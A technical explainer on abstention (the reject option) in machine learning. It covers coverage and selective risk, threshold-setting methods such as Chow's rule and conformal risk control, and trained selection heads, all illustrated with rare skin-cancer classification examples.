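# Explicit and learned abstention in machine learning, and how each handles rare inputs

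## What it means for a machine-learning system to abstain

In machine learning, abstention means declining to give a prediction, an answer or an action on a particular input. Most trained systems cannot abstain, so they return an output for every input, including those on which they are very likely wrong. Work on systems that can abstain goes back at least to 1970, and much of the literature calls this "rejection" or a "reject option". In one of the two broad designs, a separate part of the system checks each input and withholds the output when it is doubtful. In the other, the model itself has learned to abstain, as when a language model replies "I don't know" to a question about an obscure person.

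The International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC, 2019) released 25,331 labelled images of eight skin conditions for a public competition. Suppose a developer adds a ninth condition, a rare and aggressive cancer called Merkel cell carcinoma, but has only two photographs of it. A classifier that never outputs the ninth label gets only those two of the 25,333 training images wrong as a result, less than 0.01%, so training does little to teach it to recognise the disease in a new patient.

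The last layer of such a classifier computes a raw score z for each class and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which sets the probability of class k to exp(z_k) divided by the sum of exp(z_j) over all nine classes. The nine probabilities always add up to 1, and the system returns the class with the largest. It has no output for "none of these" or "too few examples to tell". The new lesion is a pink nodule. Many basal cell carcinomas are also pink, and the training set holds 3,323 images of them, according to *A novel approach toward skin cancer classification through fused deep features*. So the classifier assigns most of the probability, say 0.81, to basal cell carcinoma, a cancer that seldom spreads, and returns that label. Real systems make similar errors. *Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis* (Combalia, Codella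 and colleagues, 2022) reports that the 25 best competition entries gave a malignant label to 47.1% of the images of diseases absent from training.

Vision-language models, which take in images and text and write their diagnosis in words, are not limited to a fixed list of nine labels, but most still do poorly on rare cases. In *Mind the Rarities*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models on a benchmark they built from 6,354 published case reports covering 2,101 skin conditions, about three per condition. The best model, MedGemma-27B, named the right disease 26.1% of the time and offered a list of candidate diagnoses in 99.1% of cases. The largest model tested has 27 billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about the biggest commercial systems. Journals also publish case reports partly because the cases are unusual.

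### Predictor, rejector, coverage and selective risk

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) describes an abstaining system as a predictor h, which produces an answer, paired with a rejector r, which determines whether the system returns that answer. For an input x, the system returns either h(x) or a special symbol that means "no answer".

Coverage and selective risk describe how a system that can abstain performs. Ruggieri and Pugnana (2025), in *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don’t Know*, write g(x) = 1 when the system answers and g(x) = 0 when it abstains. Coverage is the average of g, which is the share of inputs that get an answer. Selective risk is the average of loss × g, divided by coverage. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, selective risk is the error rate among the answers given.

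Here are ten invented photographs, sorted by softmax response, which is the highest class probability and the usual confidence score for a classifier.

| Photo | True condition | Prediction | Softmax response | Right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | mole | mole | 0.99 | yes |
| 2 | mole | mole | 0.97 | yes |
| 3 | basal cell carcinoma | basal cell carcinoma | 0.94 | yes |
| 4 | melanoma | melanoma | 0.90 | yes |
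| 5 | mole | mole | 0.86 | yes |
| 6 | Merkel cell carcinoma | basal cell carcinoma | 0.81 | no |
| 7 | benign keratosis | benign keratosis | 0.72 | yes |
| 8 | melanoma | mole | 0.58 | no |
| 9 | mole | mole | 0.55 | yes |
| 10 | actinic keratosis | benign keratosis | 0.47 | no |

If the system answers all ten photographs, its coverage is 100% and its error rate is 30%. If the rejector blocks everything below 0.70, the system answers seven photographs and gets one wrong, the Merkel cell carcinoma, so coverage is 70% and selective risk is 1/7, or about 14%. Raising the threshold to 0.85 removes that error, which reduces selective risk to zero, but coverage drops to 50%. At this threshold, the system withholds its answers for photographs 7 and 9, which were correct. Declining inputs that the system would have handled correctly is called over-abstention.

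Both thresholds score 8 out of 10 on a measure that Hendrickx and colleagues discuss, which counts the cases that the system either answers correctly or rightly declines. Without a rejector, the system scores 7 out of 10. The choice between the thresholds depends on how harmful an error is compared with taking up a doctor's time, and Chow's rule of 1970 calculates a threshold from those two quantities.

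Both numbers are averages, so they can hide failures on rare inputs. If one photograph in 10,000 shows Merkel cell carcinoma and an always-answering system gets every one of them wrong, its error rate rises by only 0.01 percentage points, too little to notice. Hendrickx and colleagues therefore note that the test data must contain examples of the kind of input the rejector is meant to catch. In *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers*, Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues (2025) warn that a rejector may reduce errors only for the majority groups, widening the gap between groups while the overall error rate falls.

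### Ambiguity and novelty

The system misclassified photographs 6 and 8 for different reasons. Photograph 8 shows a melanoma that looks like a mole. The two classes overlap for images like this, and researchers call abstaining on them ambiguity rejection. Novelty rejection means abstaining on inputs that resemble nothing in the training data.

More training data does not remove ambiguity. Suppose that 60% of lesions that look just like photograph 8 are moles and 40% are melanomas. The most accurate policy is to answer "mole" every time, which is wrong 40% of the time. With ten such lesions in the training set, the classifier's estimate of that 60% has a standard error of about 15 percentage points; with a thousand, about 1.5. The extra data makes the estimate more precise but leaves the error rate at 40%. A biopsy would help because it provides information that distinguishes the two conditions,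 which the photograph lacks.

Hendrickx and colleagues also count a model of the wrong form as a case of ambiguity, such as a straight line used to separate classes with a curved boundary. A more flexible model might fit, though it often needs more data and overfits more easily. Ruggieri and Pugnana instead treat a poor choice of model as reducible uncertainty, which can be fixed by using another model, and reserve ambiguity for randomness that nothing can reduce. The disagreement is mostly about terminology, since under either classification more examples of the same kind would not solve the problem.

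An input can be novel because the training set did not cover every situation, a sensor is broken, the world has changed since training, or someone built the input to fool the model. More training data can fix this if it includes the missing kind of input. Schuster (2024), in *Abstaining Machine Learning*, gives the example of a dog-breed classifier. If all the training photographs were taken in summer, a dog in the snow may look like an outlier, and adding winter photographs solves the problem. If the input is a cat, more dog photographs will not help, and cat photographs will help only if the developer also adds a label that fits a cat.

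Schuster also points out that spotting an outlier requires only the training inputs, while spotting an ambiguous input also requires their labels and usually the trained model.

The Merkel cell carcinoma doesn't fit neatly into either type. Its class is nearly absent from training, but its image may lie close to many training images of basal cell carcinomas. A detector that measures distance from the training images could therefore miss it. The softmax response could also be high for the wrong class, because almost all the nearby training images are labeled basal cell carcinoma.

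### Three architectures

Hendrickx and colleagues sort abstaining systems by what passes between predictor and rejector at the moment of use.

A separated rejector receives only the input and works as a filter in front of the predictor. Ruggieri and Pugnana mention a medical example that blocks predictions for patients younger than those in the training data. It uses the local outlier factor, which measures how sparsely populated an input's neighbourhood is compared with the neighbourhoods around it. A separated rejector fits any predictor, including one already in service, and saves computation because blocked inputs never reach the predictor. It is also simple to build, and its reasons for abstaining are easy to see. However, it has no access to the predictor's output, so it often misses inputs on which the predictor fails. In practice, developers use it almost only to reject novel inputs.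 Hendrickx and colleagues describe one exception, a pair of networks trained together, in which the rejector learns to recognise inputs similar to those the predictor got wrong and then runs without the predictor.

A dependent rejector comes after the predictor and uses its output, most often by comparing a confidence score with a threshold. This makes ambiguity rejection possible, and it also works with an existing model. The score need not be an accurate probability; often it only has to rank likely errors below likely successes. If the ranking is poor, no threshold will separate them well. Developers usually train the predictor on all the examples and add the rejector later, which misses the chance to focus training on the examples the system will answer.

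An integrated rejector is part of the predictor itself, which has "no answer" as an extra output. The model learns to predict and to abstain together, which can work better than the other two architectures. It is harder to build, because the developer must know the predictor well enough to add this option and may have to devise a new training algorithm. Changing the rejection rate may also require retraining the whole model.

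The kinds of rejection a model can support also depend on what it estimates. Ordinary neural classifiers are discriminative, meaning they estimate the probability of each label given the input, P(Y|X), but not how common such inputs are, P(X). According to the survey, they can therefore support ambiguity rejection but not novelty rejection. Density models, which estimate P(X), have the opposite limitation. A model of the joint distribution P(X,Y) could in principle support both, but this distribution is very hard to estimate for inputs as complicated as photographs. This argument rests on what each kind of model estimates, and experiments are needed to show how softmax scores behave on unfamiliar images.

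### Two questions inside "explicit or learned"

"Explicit" and "learned" describe different properties of abstention, so a system can have both. Abstention is explicit if a separate component decides when to abstain, and learned if the criterion came from training rather than from a person's design.

Schuster draws the line by component. "Attached" systems have a distinct rejecting part, which deals with a question of its own, roughly "is this answer certain enough?" In "merged" systems abstention is one more possible reply to the original question. Schuster adds that the typical attached system does not learn to abstain at all, since the programmer tells it when to. That holds for a threshold and fails for a separate error predictor, a second model trained to estimate whether the first model's answer is wrong. Five common systems fall out like this:

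| System | Own component? | Where the criterion comes from | How people adjust it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rule ("no predictions for patients under 18") | yes | a person | edit the rule |
| Threshold on confidence | yes | a person picks the score and the cut-off, often with held-out labelled examples; training produced the score | move the cut-off |
| Trained selection head | partly: its own output, on layers it shares with the predictor | training, together with the predictor | move the cut-off on its output, or retrain |
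| Separate error predictor | yes | training, on a record of right and wrong answers | move the cut-off on its output |
| Language model that replies "I don't know" | no | training | retrain, or change the prompt |

In explicit abstention, an identifiable component determines when the system abstains, using its own adjustable setting and its own criterion, regardless of where that criterion came from. The top four rows are explicit. The bottom row is learned abstention, in which abstaining is part of the trained model's behaviour and no separate component controls it. Schuster classifies networks with a selection head, such as SelectiveNet, as merged systems because they learn to predict and abstain in a single process. However, the selection head fits the definition of explicit abstention, because an engineer can read its score and change its cut-off without touching the rest of the network.

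Whether a rejector is a separate component and whether its criterion is learned are different questions. Lenders and colleagues, for example, added a separate rejector to an ordinary classifier, using readable rules to flag predictions that may be unfair. In their illustration, a rule predicts low income with 90% confidence for Black people with a master's degree, compared with 40% for everyone else with that degree. The rules resemble hand-written ones, but an algorithm extracts them from data, so much of the rejector's criterion is learned.

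A system with no separate, adjustable part for abstaining has to learn when to abstain during training. Schuster distinguishes two ways of doing this. In the first, people label some training inputs "abstain", as developers do when they train a language model on questions paired with "I don't know". Labelling takes time, and people are often poor judges of which inputs a machine will find hard. The second leaves the labels unchanged but sets the penalty to 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right one and a value in between, such as 0.2, for abstaining. The model then learns to abstain when doing so carries a lower expected penalty than answering. Developers can still adjust the penalty for abstaining, but they have to retrain the model each time.

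Hendrickx and colleagues count transparency among the benefits of a separated rejector, but Schuster argues that merged systems are better able to explain their abstentions. For rare inputs, whether the criterion is designed or trained probably matters at least as much as whether it is separate or merged. A designed criterion covers the cases its author foresaw, while a trained one has to generalize to rare cases from training examples that include hardly any of them. Whether it does so has to be tested for each method.

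### Five kinds of rare input

"Rare" covers several situations:

- A rare class is on the list of answers but has few examples. In the 2019 skin competition, 12,875 training images show moles and 239 show dermatofibroma, a benign skin growth.
- A small group is a part of the population with few examples, spread across the classes. Some dermatology systems do worse on darker skin, and *Effect of Fitzpatrick Skin Type Prompting on Diagnostic Accuracy* attributes this partly to the scarcity of such images in training data.
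- An unseen category has no training examples and no label of its own. The competition's test set of 8,238 images included 2,047 "unknown" ones, according to *Adaptive class rebalancing and spatial-aware metadata fusion for long-tailed skin lesion classification*.
- A new domain brings familiar categories from an unfamiliar source, such as a mole photographed in a country that supplied no training images.
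- A seldom-mentioned fact is one that a language model met once or twice in its training text, for instance the birthplace of a minor nineteenth-century botanist.

A rejector can handle one kind of rare input and fail on another. A detector that measures distance from the training images may catch the foreign clinic's photographs because the camera and lighting differ, but miss a rare tumour photographed with the usual camera. It may also block foreign photographs that the predictor would have classified correctly. An error predictor can learn that dermatofibromas tend to be misclassified if its training data contains enough of them, but it has no examples to learn from for an unseen category. The question about the botanist may be worded in an ordinary way ("Where was she born?") even though the fact is rare, so a check on how unusual the input looks has little evidence for rejecting it.

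## Setting the threshold on a confidence score

The simplest explicit rejector compares a confidence score with a fixed cut-off, as in the example of the ten photographs. It is easy to tune because only one number has to change, and a new cut-off takes effect with the next input. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage for a given classifier and score at every possible cut-off. A developer can choose a point on the curve by assigning penalties to errors and abstentions or by setting a maximum error rate.

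### Chow's rule

Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 1, a right answer has a loss of 0 and abstaining has a loss of c. If the most probable class has probability p, answering with that class has an expected loss of 1 − p. This is no greater than the loss from abstaining when 1 − p ≤ c. Chow's rule is therefore to answer when p ≥ 1 − c and abstain otherwise.

With c = 0.1, the threshold is 0.90. The system answers photographs 1 to 4 correctly and abstains on the other six, for a total loss of 0.6. If abstaining becomes more harmful, say because the nearest dermatologist has a long waiting list, the developer might raise c to 0.3. This lowers the threshold to 0.70 without any retraining. The system then makes one error and abstains three times, for a total loss of 1 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.9.

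On these ten photographs, a cut-off of 0.85 would have given a total cost of only 1.5 at c = 0.3. The rule minimises the expected cost when p is the true probability, but another cut-off can still do better on a sample this small. The 0.81 on the Merkel cell carcinoma is a more lasting problem. It should mean that 81 in 100 lesions that look like this one are basal cell carcinomas, but a classifier that has seen two Merkel cell carcinomas has little basis for that figure. Liang, Peng and Sun (2024) note in *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* that the optimal rule depends on true class probabilities, which are hard to obtain in practice.

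The rule also works when some errors are worse than others. The system computes the expected loss of each possible answer and abstains if the lowest exceeds c. Take the lesions that are moles 60% of the time and melanomas 40% of the time. Suppose calling a melanoma a mole has a loss of 1, and calling a mole a melanoma has a loss of 0.1. The expected loss is then 0.4 for answering "mole" and 0.06 for answering "melanoma". With c = 0.1, the system should answer "melanoma", although that is the less probable class. If both errors had a loss of 1, it should abstain.

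Someone still has to specify the costs of mistakes and abstentions. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives the example of a self-driving system that can hand control back to the driver. It is hard to say how costly a needless handover is relative to a mistake. The paper starts from a target error rate instead.

### Selection with Guaranteed Risk

Their algorithm, Selection with Guaranteed Risk, takes a trained classifier, a confidence score, a calibration set of m labelled examples, a target error rate r* and a small number δ, the acceptable probability that the guarantee fails. The score only has to rank the inputs. The search for a threshold runs as follows:

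1. Compute the score of every calibration example and sort the examples by it.
2. Take the score of the middle example as the trial threshold, and accept every example that scores at least that much.
3. Count the errors among the accepted examples and compute an upper bound b on the true error rate.
4. If b is below r*, try a lower threshold, which accepts more inputs. Otherwise try a higher one.
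5. Halve the remaining range and repeat, for log₂ m rounds in all, rounded up. Return the last threshold together with its bound.

The bound b in step 3 comes from the binomial distribution. If k of the n accepted examples are wrong, b is the error rate at which the probability of k or fewer errors is δ. A true error rate above b would make so few errors even less likely. Each round adds another chance that a lucky sample will make the bound too low, so the algorithm divides δ by the number of rounds. With 5,000 calibration examples there are 13 rounds, and δ = 0.001 becomes about 0.00008 per round. If the first round accepted 2,500 examples and found no errors, the bound would be 0.38%.

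Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the algorithm on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, using about 5,000 images for calibration and 5,000 for testing. Without abstention, the network misclassified 6.46% of images. With a target error rate of 2%, it answered 84.7% of the test images and misclassified 1.49% of those. With a target of 1%, it answered 78.6% and misclassified 0.92% of those.

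The paper's measured error rates on test images are more convincing than its reported bounds. For the 1% target, the calibration figures imply about 31 errors among 3,900 accepted images. With δ = 0.001, the algorithm's formula then gives a bound near 1.5%, but the paper's table lists 0.99%. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a threshold chosen on one random half of a dataset transfers to the other half, but weaker evidence that the 1% limit holds with 99.9% confidence.

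The guarantee requires calibration examples drawn independently from the population the system will be used on, and a score that ranks errors reasonably well. If the score is very poor, the bound still holds but may be far above the target, because no threshold reaches the target.

### Conformal abstention

Conformal prediction methods use a calibration set to attach a guarantee to any model's output. They usually return a set of labels that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this guarantee differs from a limit on the error rate among accepted answers. A later extension, conformal risk control, limits the expected value of other losses, and developers can use it to set an abstention threshold.

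*Pause and Reflect* (Gu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) applies a confidence threshold to language models solving mathematics problems. The model writes 16 separate solutions to each problem, and a second model scores each one. The system then chooses an answer by a weighted vote, with each solution's weight depending on its score. The confidence score is the winning answer's share of the total weight, and the system abstains unless this share exceeds a threshold.

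The threshold was set using 200 labelled calibration problems. For a target α, it was the lowest threshold at which the share of calibration problems answered wrongly was at most α − (1 − α)/n, where n is the number of calibration problems. For α = 10% and n = 200, this limit is 9.55%, so at most 19 of the 200 problems may be answered wrongly. Subtracting (1 − α)/n accounts for the new problem, whose answer nobody has checked. The calibration set needs at least 9 problems for a 10% target and at least 99 for a 1% target, because with fewer the limit is negative and no threshold can meet it.

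| Problems and model | Accuracy of weighted vote | Target | Coverage | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 87.4% | 10% | 95% | 90.1% |
| Same | 87.4% | 5% | 80% | 94.9% |
| Hard competition, Qwen3-8B | 53.4% | 10% | 55% | 83.2% |
| Same | 53.4% | 5% | 45% | 90.2% |

The target limits the share of all problems that receive a wrong answer. In the third row, the system answers 55% of the problems and gets 16.8% of those wrong, so about 9% of all problems receive a wrong answer, which is within the 10% limit. However, a user who receives an answer has a 16.8% chance that it is wrong.

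Limiting the error rate among the answers is harder, because that rate can rise with the threshold. Among the ten photographs, raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.75 removes photograph 7, which was correct. One wrong answer remains, so selective risk rises from 1/7 to 1/6. Ordinary conformal risk control requires a loss that never increases as the threshold rises. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) describes several newer methods for limiting selective risk, including COIN, which uses upper confidence bounds much as Geifman and El-Yaniv did. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) uses two thresholds, one to accept or reject the input and one to set how many candidate labels the system returns for it.

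Conformal guarantees assume that the calibration data and the new input are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change the probability of the sequence. Independent draws from one population are exchangeable, but photographs from one hospital followed by photographs from another usually are not. Gu and colleagues say that their guarantee does not extend directly to such shifts. Their guarantee also holds only on average over possible calibration sets and test problems, so it does not cover any particular problem or type of problem.

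The guarantee holds even when the score is useless, because a system that always abstains never gives a wrong answer. Gu and colleagues prove that abstaining raises accuracy only if correct answers score above the threshold more often than wrong ones do. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, this difference was small and abstention helped little. The guarantee does not depend on model size, but the coverage figures may not carry over to the strongest current systems, since the largest model they tested had 14 billion parameters.

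### How an average guarantee hides rare inputs

Suppose a system accepts 8,000 common inputs and gets 1.5% of them wrong, and accepts 100 rare inputs and gets 40% of them wrong. It makes 120 errors on the common inputs and 40 on the rare ones, or 160 errors in 8,100 answers, which is an overall error rate of 1.98%. The system meets a 2% limit on overall error even though it is wrong on 40% of the rare inputs it accepts.

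The guarantee can also fail when the mix of inputs changes, because exchangeability no longer holds. If 200 of the 8,100 accepted inputs were rare instead of 100, the overall rate would be 2.45% with the same classifier and threshold.

To guarantee anything about rare inputs, a developer needs labelled examples of them that the system accepts. If the system gets all n of these right, the binomial bound simplifies to (1 − b)ⁿ = δ. For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05, and solving for n gives the middle column below. The last column shows how much a single error adds.

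| Error rate to rule out | Accepted examples needed with no errors | With one error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% or more | 29 | 46 |
| 5% or more | 59 | 93 |
| 1% or more | 299 | 473 |

These figures apply to one threshold fixed in advance. Searching over several thresholds, as Selection with Guaranteed Risk does, requires more examples.

Few rare categories have that much data. If a developer held back all 239 dermatofibroma images from the 2019 skin competition for calibration, none would be left for training, and even if the system classified every one correctly, its true error rate on dermatofibroma could still be 1.2%. With the two photographs of Merkel cell carcinoma, two correct answers would be compatible with an error rate of 78%.

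Collecting the examples by random sampling is slow. In the example above, one accepted input in 81 is rare, so finding 299 rare ones requires labelling about 24,000 accepted inputs. If one in 10,000 were rare, it would require labelling about three million. Developers can reduce the labelling by deliberately searching for rare cases, but then they need a separate calibration set for those cases, because the combined set no longer has the same proportion of rare inputs as real use.

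In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) tested three language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on multiple-choice science questions, with an error limit of 10%. When the mix of easy and hard questions changed between calibration and test, the error rate with a single threshold exceeded the limit in up to 47% of trials. They had sorted the questions by the model's own confidence, which could have produced the effect artificially, but it persisted when they sorted them by another model's score.

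The remedy is to set a separate threshold for each group and divide δ among the groups, so that all the limits hold at once. In 500 trials neither Qwen3-4B nor Llama-3.1-8B broke the limit, which by the same binomial reasoning is compatible with a true violation rate of up to 0.6%. Coverage fell from 84.9% to 47.8% for Qwen and from 69.5% to 47.5% for Llama. Qwen's error rate among its answers fell to 1.8%, far below the permitted 10%, so the method withheld many answers that the limit would have allowed.

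The method offers least to the rarest groups. It drops any group with fewer than 30 calibration examples and applies the threshold of the larger group around it, so the guarantee again holds only on average across that larger group. Even 30 examples may be too few. With five groups and δ = 0.05, each group has a δ of 0.01, and certifying a 10% limit on the error rate takes 44 accepted examples without an error. To protect small groups, a developer would have to make the system abstain on any group it cannot certify, which would be safe but would withhold the service from people in those groups. The method also requires knowing which group each new input belongs to, and a category that nobody anticipated has neither a group label nor calibration examples.

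### Repairing a poor score after training

All of these methods choose a point on the risk-coverage curve, but if the confidence score is poor, there may be no acceptable point. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (Cattelan and Silva, 2023) examined 84 classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. One of them, EfficientNet-V2-XL, classified images well, but no threshold on its softmax response brought its selective risk below 5%. At low coverage, raising the threshold increased the error rate because some of the model's most confident answers were wrong.

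The score can be repaired without retraining the network. For each image, the repair takes the classifier's logits (its raw scores before the softmax function), subtracts their average, divides them by their p-norm and uses the largest result as the confidence score. The p-norm, (|z₁|ᵖ + |z₂|ᵖ + …)^(1/p), measures the overall size of the logits, and a larger p gives more weight to the largest ones. These steps keep the classes in the same order, so the predicted class stays the same, but they can change how confident the system is about one image compared with another. After the repair, EfficientNet-V2-XL reached a 2% error rate at 55.3% coverage.

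The repair gave a noticeable gain for 58 of the 84 classifiers. For the other 26, the softmax response was already about as good as any alternative tested, so it was kept. Choosing p took fewer than 500 labelled images, which is fewer than one for every two classes and too few to represent every rare class. The gains are also averages over the whole test set, so they do not show that the repaired score ranks errors on rare classes any better.

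Cattelan and Silva found that the classifiers with the most to gain from a better confidence score were underconfident, although overconfidence is usually blamed when such scores fail. These networks spread too much probability over unlikely classes. Cattelan and Silva suspect the cause is training methods that replace a definite label with a softened one, such as "90% dog", but they did not establish this.

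Better-calibrated probabilities don't necessarily help a threshold separate errors from correct answers. A score is calibrated if, for instance, answers with a score of 0.8 are right 80% of the time. A classifier that is right 80% of the time and always reports 0.8 is perfectly calibrated, but its errors and correct answers all get the same score, so no threshold can separate them. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, likewise concludes that calibration alone cannot fix errors in how a score ranks answers. Chow's rule does need calibrated probabilities, so a developer who improves the ranking may have to recalibrate the new score before using the rule to set a threshold.

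### The scale problem of softmax scores

Multiplying all of a classifier's logits by the same number never changes a prediction, but it can change which of two inputs has the higher softmax response. Consider two inputs and three classes:

| | Logits | Softmax response | Softmax response, logits × 4 | Gap between top two logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input A | 3, 2, −7 | 0.731 | 0.982 | 1.0 |
| Input B | 3, 1.7, 1.7 | 0.647 | 0.989 | 1.3 |

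With the original logits, A has the higher score, and a threshold of 0.70 accepts A and rejects B. After the multiplication, B has the higher score. This happens because the softmax response depends on the gaps between the top logit and the others. At a small scale, B's two moderately close competing logits together lower the score more than A's single closer one does, while at a large scale only the closest competitor matters. Liang and colleagues point out that no scale is natural, so an arbitrary feature of training partly determines which inputs the system declines.

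One proposed confidence score is the gap between the two largest logits. Suppose this gap is 1.0 for input A and 1.3 for input B. Multiplying all the logits by 4 turns the gaps into 4.0 and 5.2, so B still has the higher score. Cattelan and Silva's method also prevents such scaling from changing the ranking, because it divides the logits by their norm, which cancels any common factor.

The choice of score can matter a great deal when the test data differ from the training data. Liang and colleagues tested EVA, an ImageNet classifier with 88.8% accuracy, on a mix of ordinary test images and photographs of objects outside its 1,000 classes, for which every answer is wrong. The selective risk, averaged over all coverage levels up to 10%, where only the most confident answers remain, was 13.1% for the softmax response and 1.0% for the gap. On ordinary images alone, the figures were 3.2% and 0.2%.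 Averaged over all coverage levels in the mixed test, the risks were close, at 12.6% and 11.7%, so the gap's advantage is almost entirely in the most confident answers.

The advantage did not appear on every dataset. On wildlife photographs that included new camera locations, the softmax response did slightly better at low coverage, with 1.4% against 1.8%. On product reviews from new users, the two were about equal. Scale sensitivity is a defect of the softmax response, but the harm it does depends on the classifier and the data.

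A better ranking also doesn't determine where to put the threshold after the data change. Cattelan and Silva tuned their repair on clean photographs and tested it on corrupted ones, using a network that was right 80.8% of the time on clean images. At the second of five levels of corruption, its accuracy fell to 58.9%. By abstaining, the network could regain its original accuracy on the images it still classified, which were 52.3% of the total with the softmax response and 58.6% with the repaired score. Finding the right threshold for this requires labelled corrupted images. A developer who kept the old threshold would have no guarantee about the new error rate, and Liang and colleagues leave the choice of threshold under such shifts to future work.

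## Trained selection components against the classifier's own confidence

Softmax response comes from a network trained to classify inputs, but not to flag its own errors. From 2019 onwards, several groups tried to improve on it by training part of the network to decide which inputs to answer. In later tests, simply thresholding the softmax response has mostly worked better, at least on image and tabular data.

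### SelectiveNet's three heads

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019) built *SelectiveNet*, a network whose shared layers feed three small output parts, called heads. The prediction head f gives the class probabilities. The selection head g gives a number between 0 and 1, and the system answers if that number is high enough. The auxiliary head h makes the same kind of prediction as f but is used only during training.

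The idea is to let the network concentrate on the inputs it will answer. Geifman and El-Yaniv compare it to a student who has to answer five of ten exam questions and studies only the five easiest topics. The developer picks a target coverage c, and training minimises this loss:

L = α × [R + λ × max(0, c − φ)²] + (1 − α) × H

- R is the selective risk on a batch of training images, with g now allowed to be a fraction. The loss for each image is the cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that f gives to the right class. An image with a low g counts for little.
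- φ is the average of g, which stands for coverage. The squared term penalises coverage below the target and is zero otherwise. Geifman and El-Yaniv set its weight λ to 32.
- H is the average cross-entropy loss of the auxiliary head, in which every image counts equally. With α = 0.5, the two halves of the loss have equal weight.

Suppose four images have losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 2.0. If g is 1 for all of them, R is 0.6. Setting g to 0 for the last image cuts R to 0.13 and coverage to 75%. With a target of 75% there is no penalty, so rejecting the hard image lowers the total loss. With a target of 90%, the penalty is 32 × 0.15² = 0.72, which brings the total to 0.85, higher than the 0.6 from selecting all four images. Setting g to 0.6 for the last image gives 90% coverage and an R of 0.44 with no penalty, which is lower than both totals.

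The network has an auxiliary head because it could otherwise settle on a set of "easy" images before learning any useful features, and then overfit to them.

Coverage on new images can still miss the target. On CIFAR-10, a network trained for 70% coverage answered 77.3% of the test images when the cut-off on g was 0.5. Developers can correct this by moving the cut-off until the network answers the target share of a held-out set. The held-out images don't need labels, because coverage depends only on g. With 5,000 held-out images, the true coverage is within 2.8 percentage points of the target with 99.9% probability.

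Moving the cut-off is quick, but SelectiveNet works best at the coverage it was trained for, so a large change in coverage calls for training a new network.

In the original CIFAR-10 experiment, SelectiveNet had a lower error rate than softmax response at every coverage level below 100%. At 80% coverage, the error rate was 0.86% for SelectiveNet and 1.05% for softmax response. At 70%, the rates were 0.32% and 0.42%, or about 22 and 29 errors on 7,000 answered images. With so few errors, it is hard to tell good methods apart on this dataset.

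### An extra class for abstaining

Deep Gamblers (2019) and Self-Adaptive Training (2020) add one more output to the classifier, so that a problem with C classes has C + 1 outputs. No training image is labeled "abstain", but the loss function rewards putting probability on the extra output when an image is hard. The system abstains when that probability exceeds a cut-off, which can be adjusted to reach any coverage level without retraining the network.

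Deep Gamblers treats abstaining as money that a gambler keeps back. The loss for one image is −log(p_y + p_a/o), where p_y is the probability given to the right class and p_a is the probability given to abstaining. The developer chooses o, which must lie between 1 and the number of classes, C. With o = 2, putting all the probability on abstaining gives a loss of log 2, or 0.69, whatever the right class is. Spreading the probability evenly over 100 classes gives a loss of 4.6, so a network that cannot tell the classes apart does better to abstain. At o = 1, abstaining would give zero loss, so the network could minimize its loss without classifying any images. At o = C, abstaining would give the same loss as spreading the probability evenly over the classes.

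Self-Adaptive Training also changes the labels during training. Each image has a target t, the weight that the loss gives to its labelled class. The target starts at 1, and after a warm-up period each update moves it slightly towards the network's current probability for that class. The loss is −[t × log p_y + (1 − t) × log p_a], where p_y and p_a are the probabilities that the network gives to the labelled class and to abstaining. Suppose the network keeps giving the labelled class a probability of 0.2, and each update keeps 90% of the old target. After ten updates t has fallen to 0.48, so slightly more than half of the weight now pushes the network to abstain on that image. This is useful if the image is mislabelled or too blurred to classify. If it is one of the few examples of a rare class, the same process may stop the network from learning that class.

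### Discarding the selection component

In *Towards Better Selective Classification*, Feng, Ahmed and colleagues (2023) trained all three kinds of model, then discarded their selection components. They ignored SelectiveNet's selection head, and for the other two models they ignored the abstain output and recomputed the softmax over the original classes. They then ranked the test images by softmax response and set a threshold for each coverage level.

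Their main test used ImageNet100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, with three training runs per method. The table gives error rates in per cent. Where a cell has two numbers, the first is the error rate with the model's own selection score and the second is the error rate with softmax response from the same network.

| Coverage | Plain classifier, softmax response | SelectiveNet | Deep Gamblers | Self-Adaptive Training |
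|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 14.32 | 13.77 | 13.49 | 13.58 |
| 90% | 8.96 | 9.44 → 7.89 | 8.42 → 8.11 | 8.80 → 8.04 |
| 80% | 4.99 | 6.00 → 4.47 | 5.21 → 4.52 | 5.20 → 4.46 |
| 70% | 2.83 | 3.38 → 2.21 | 3.30 → 2.58 | 2.71 → 2.33 |
| 50% | 1.08 | 1.05 → 0.85 | 1.55 → 1.31 | 1.18 → 0.88 |

For all three models, softmax response worked better than the model's own selection score. At 80% coverage, using it in place of SelectiveNet's selection head reduced the errors from about 240 to 179 on 4,000 answered images. An ordinary classifier with a plain confidence threshold made about 200 errors. That was fewer than any of the three models made with its own selection score, but the differences from Deep Gamblers and Self-Adaptive Training were within the variation between runs.

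The result held on other image sets. On Food101, photographs of 101 dishes, the switch reduced the error rate of Self-Adaptive Training at 70% coverage from 4.89% to 3.52%. On Stanford Cars, which covers 196 types of car, the reduction was smaller, from 21.34% to 20.70%. On CIFAR-10, however, Deep Gamblers did slightly better with its own score at 70% coverage (0.30% error against 0.43%), though Feng and colleagues consider error rates this low too close together to support a conclusion.

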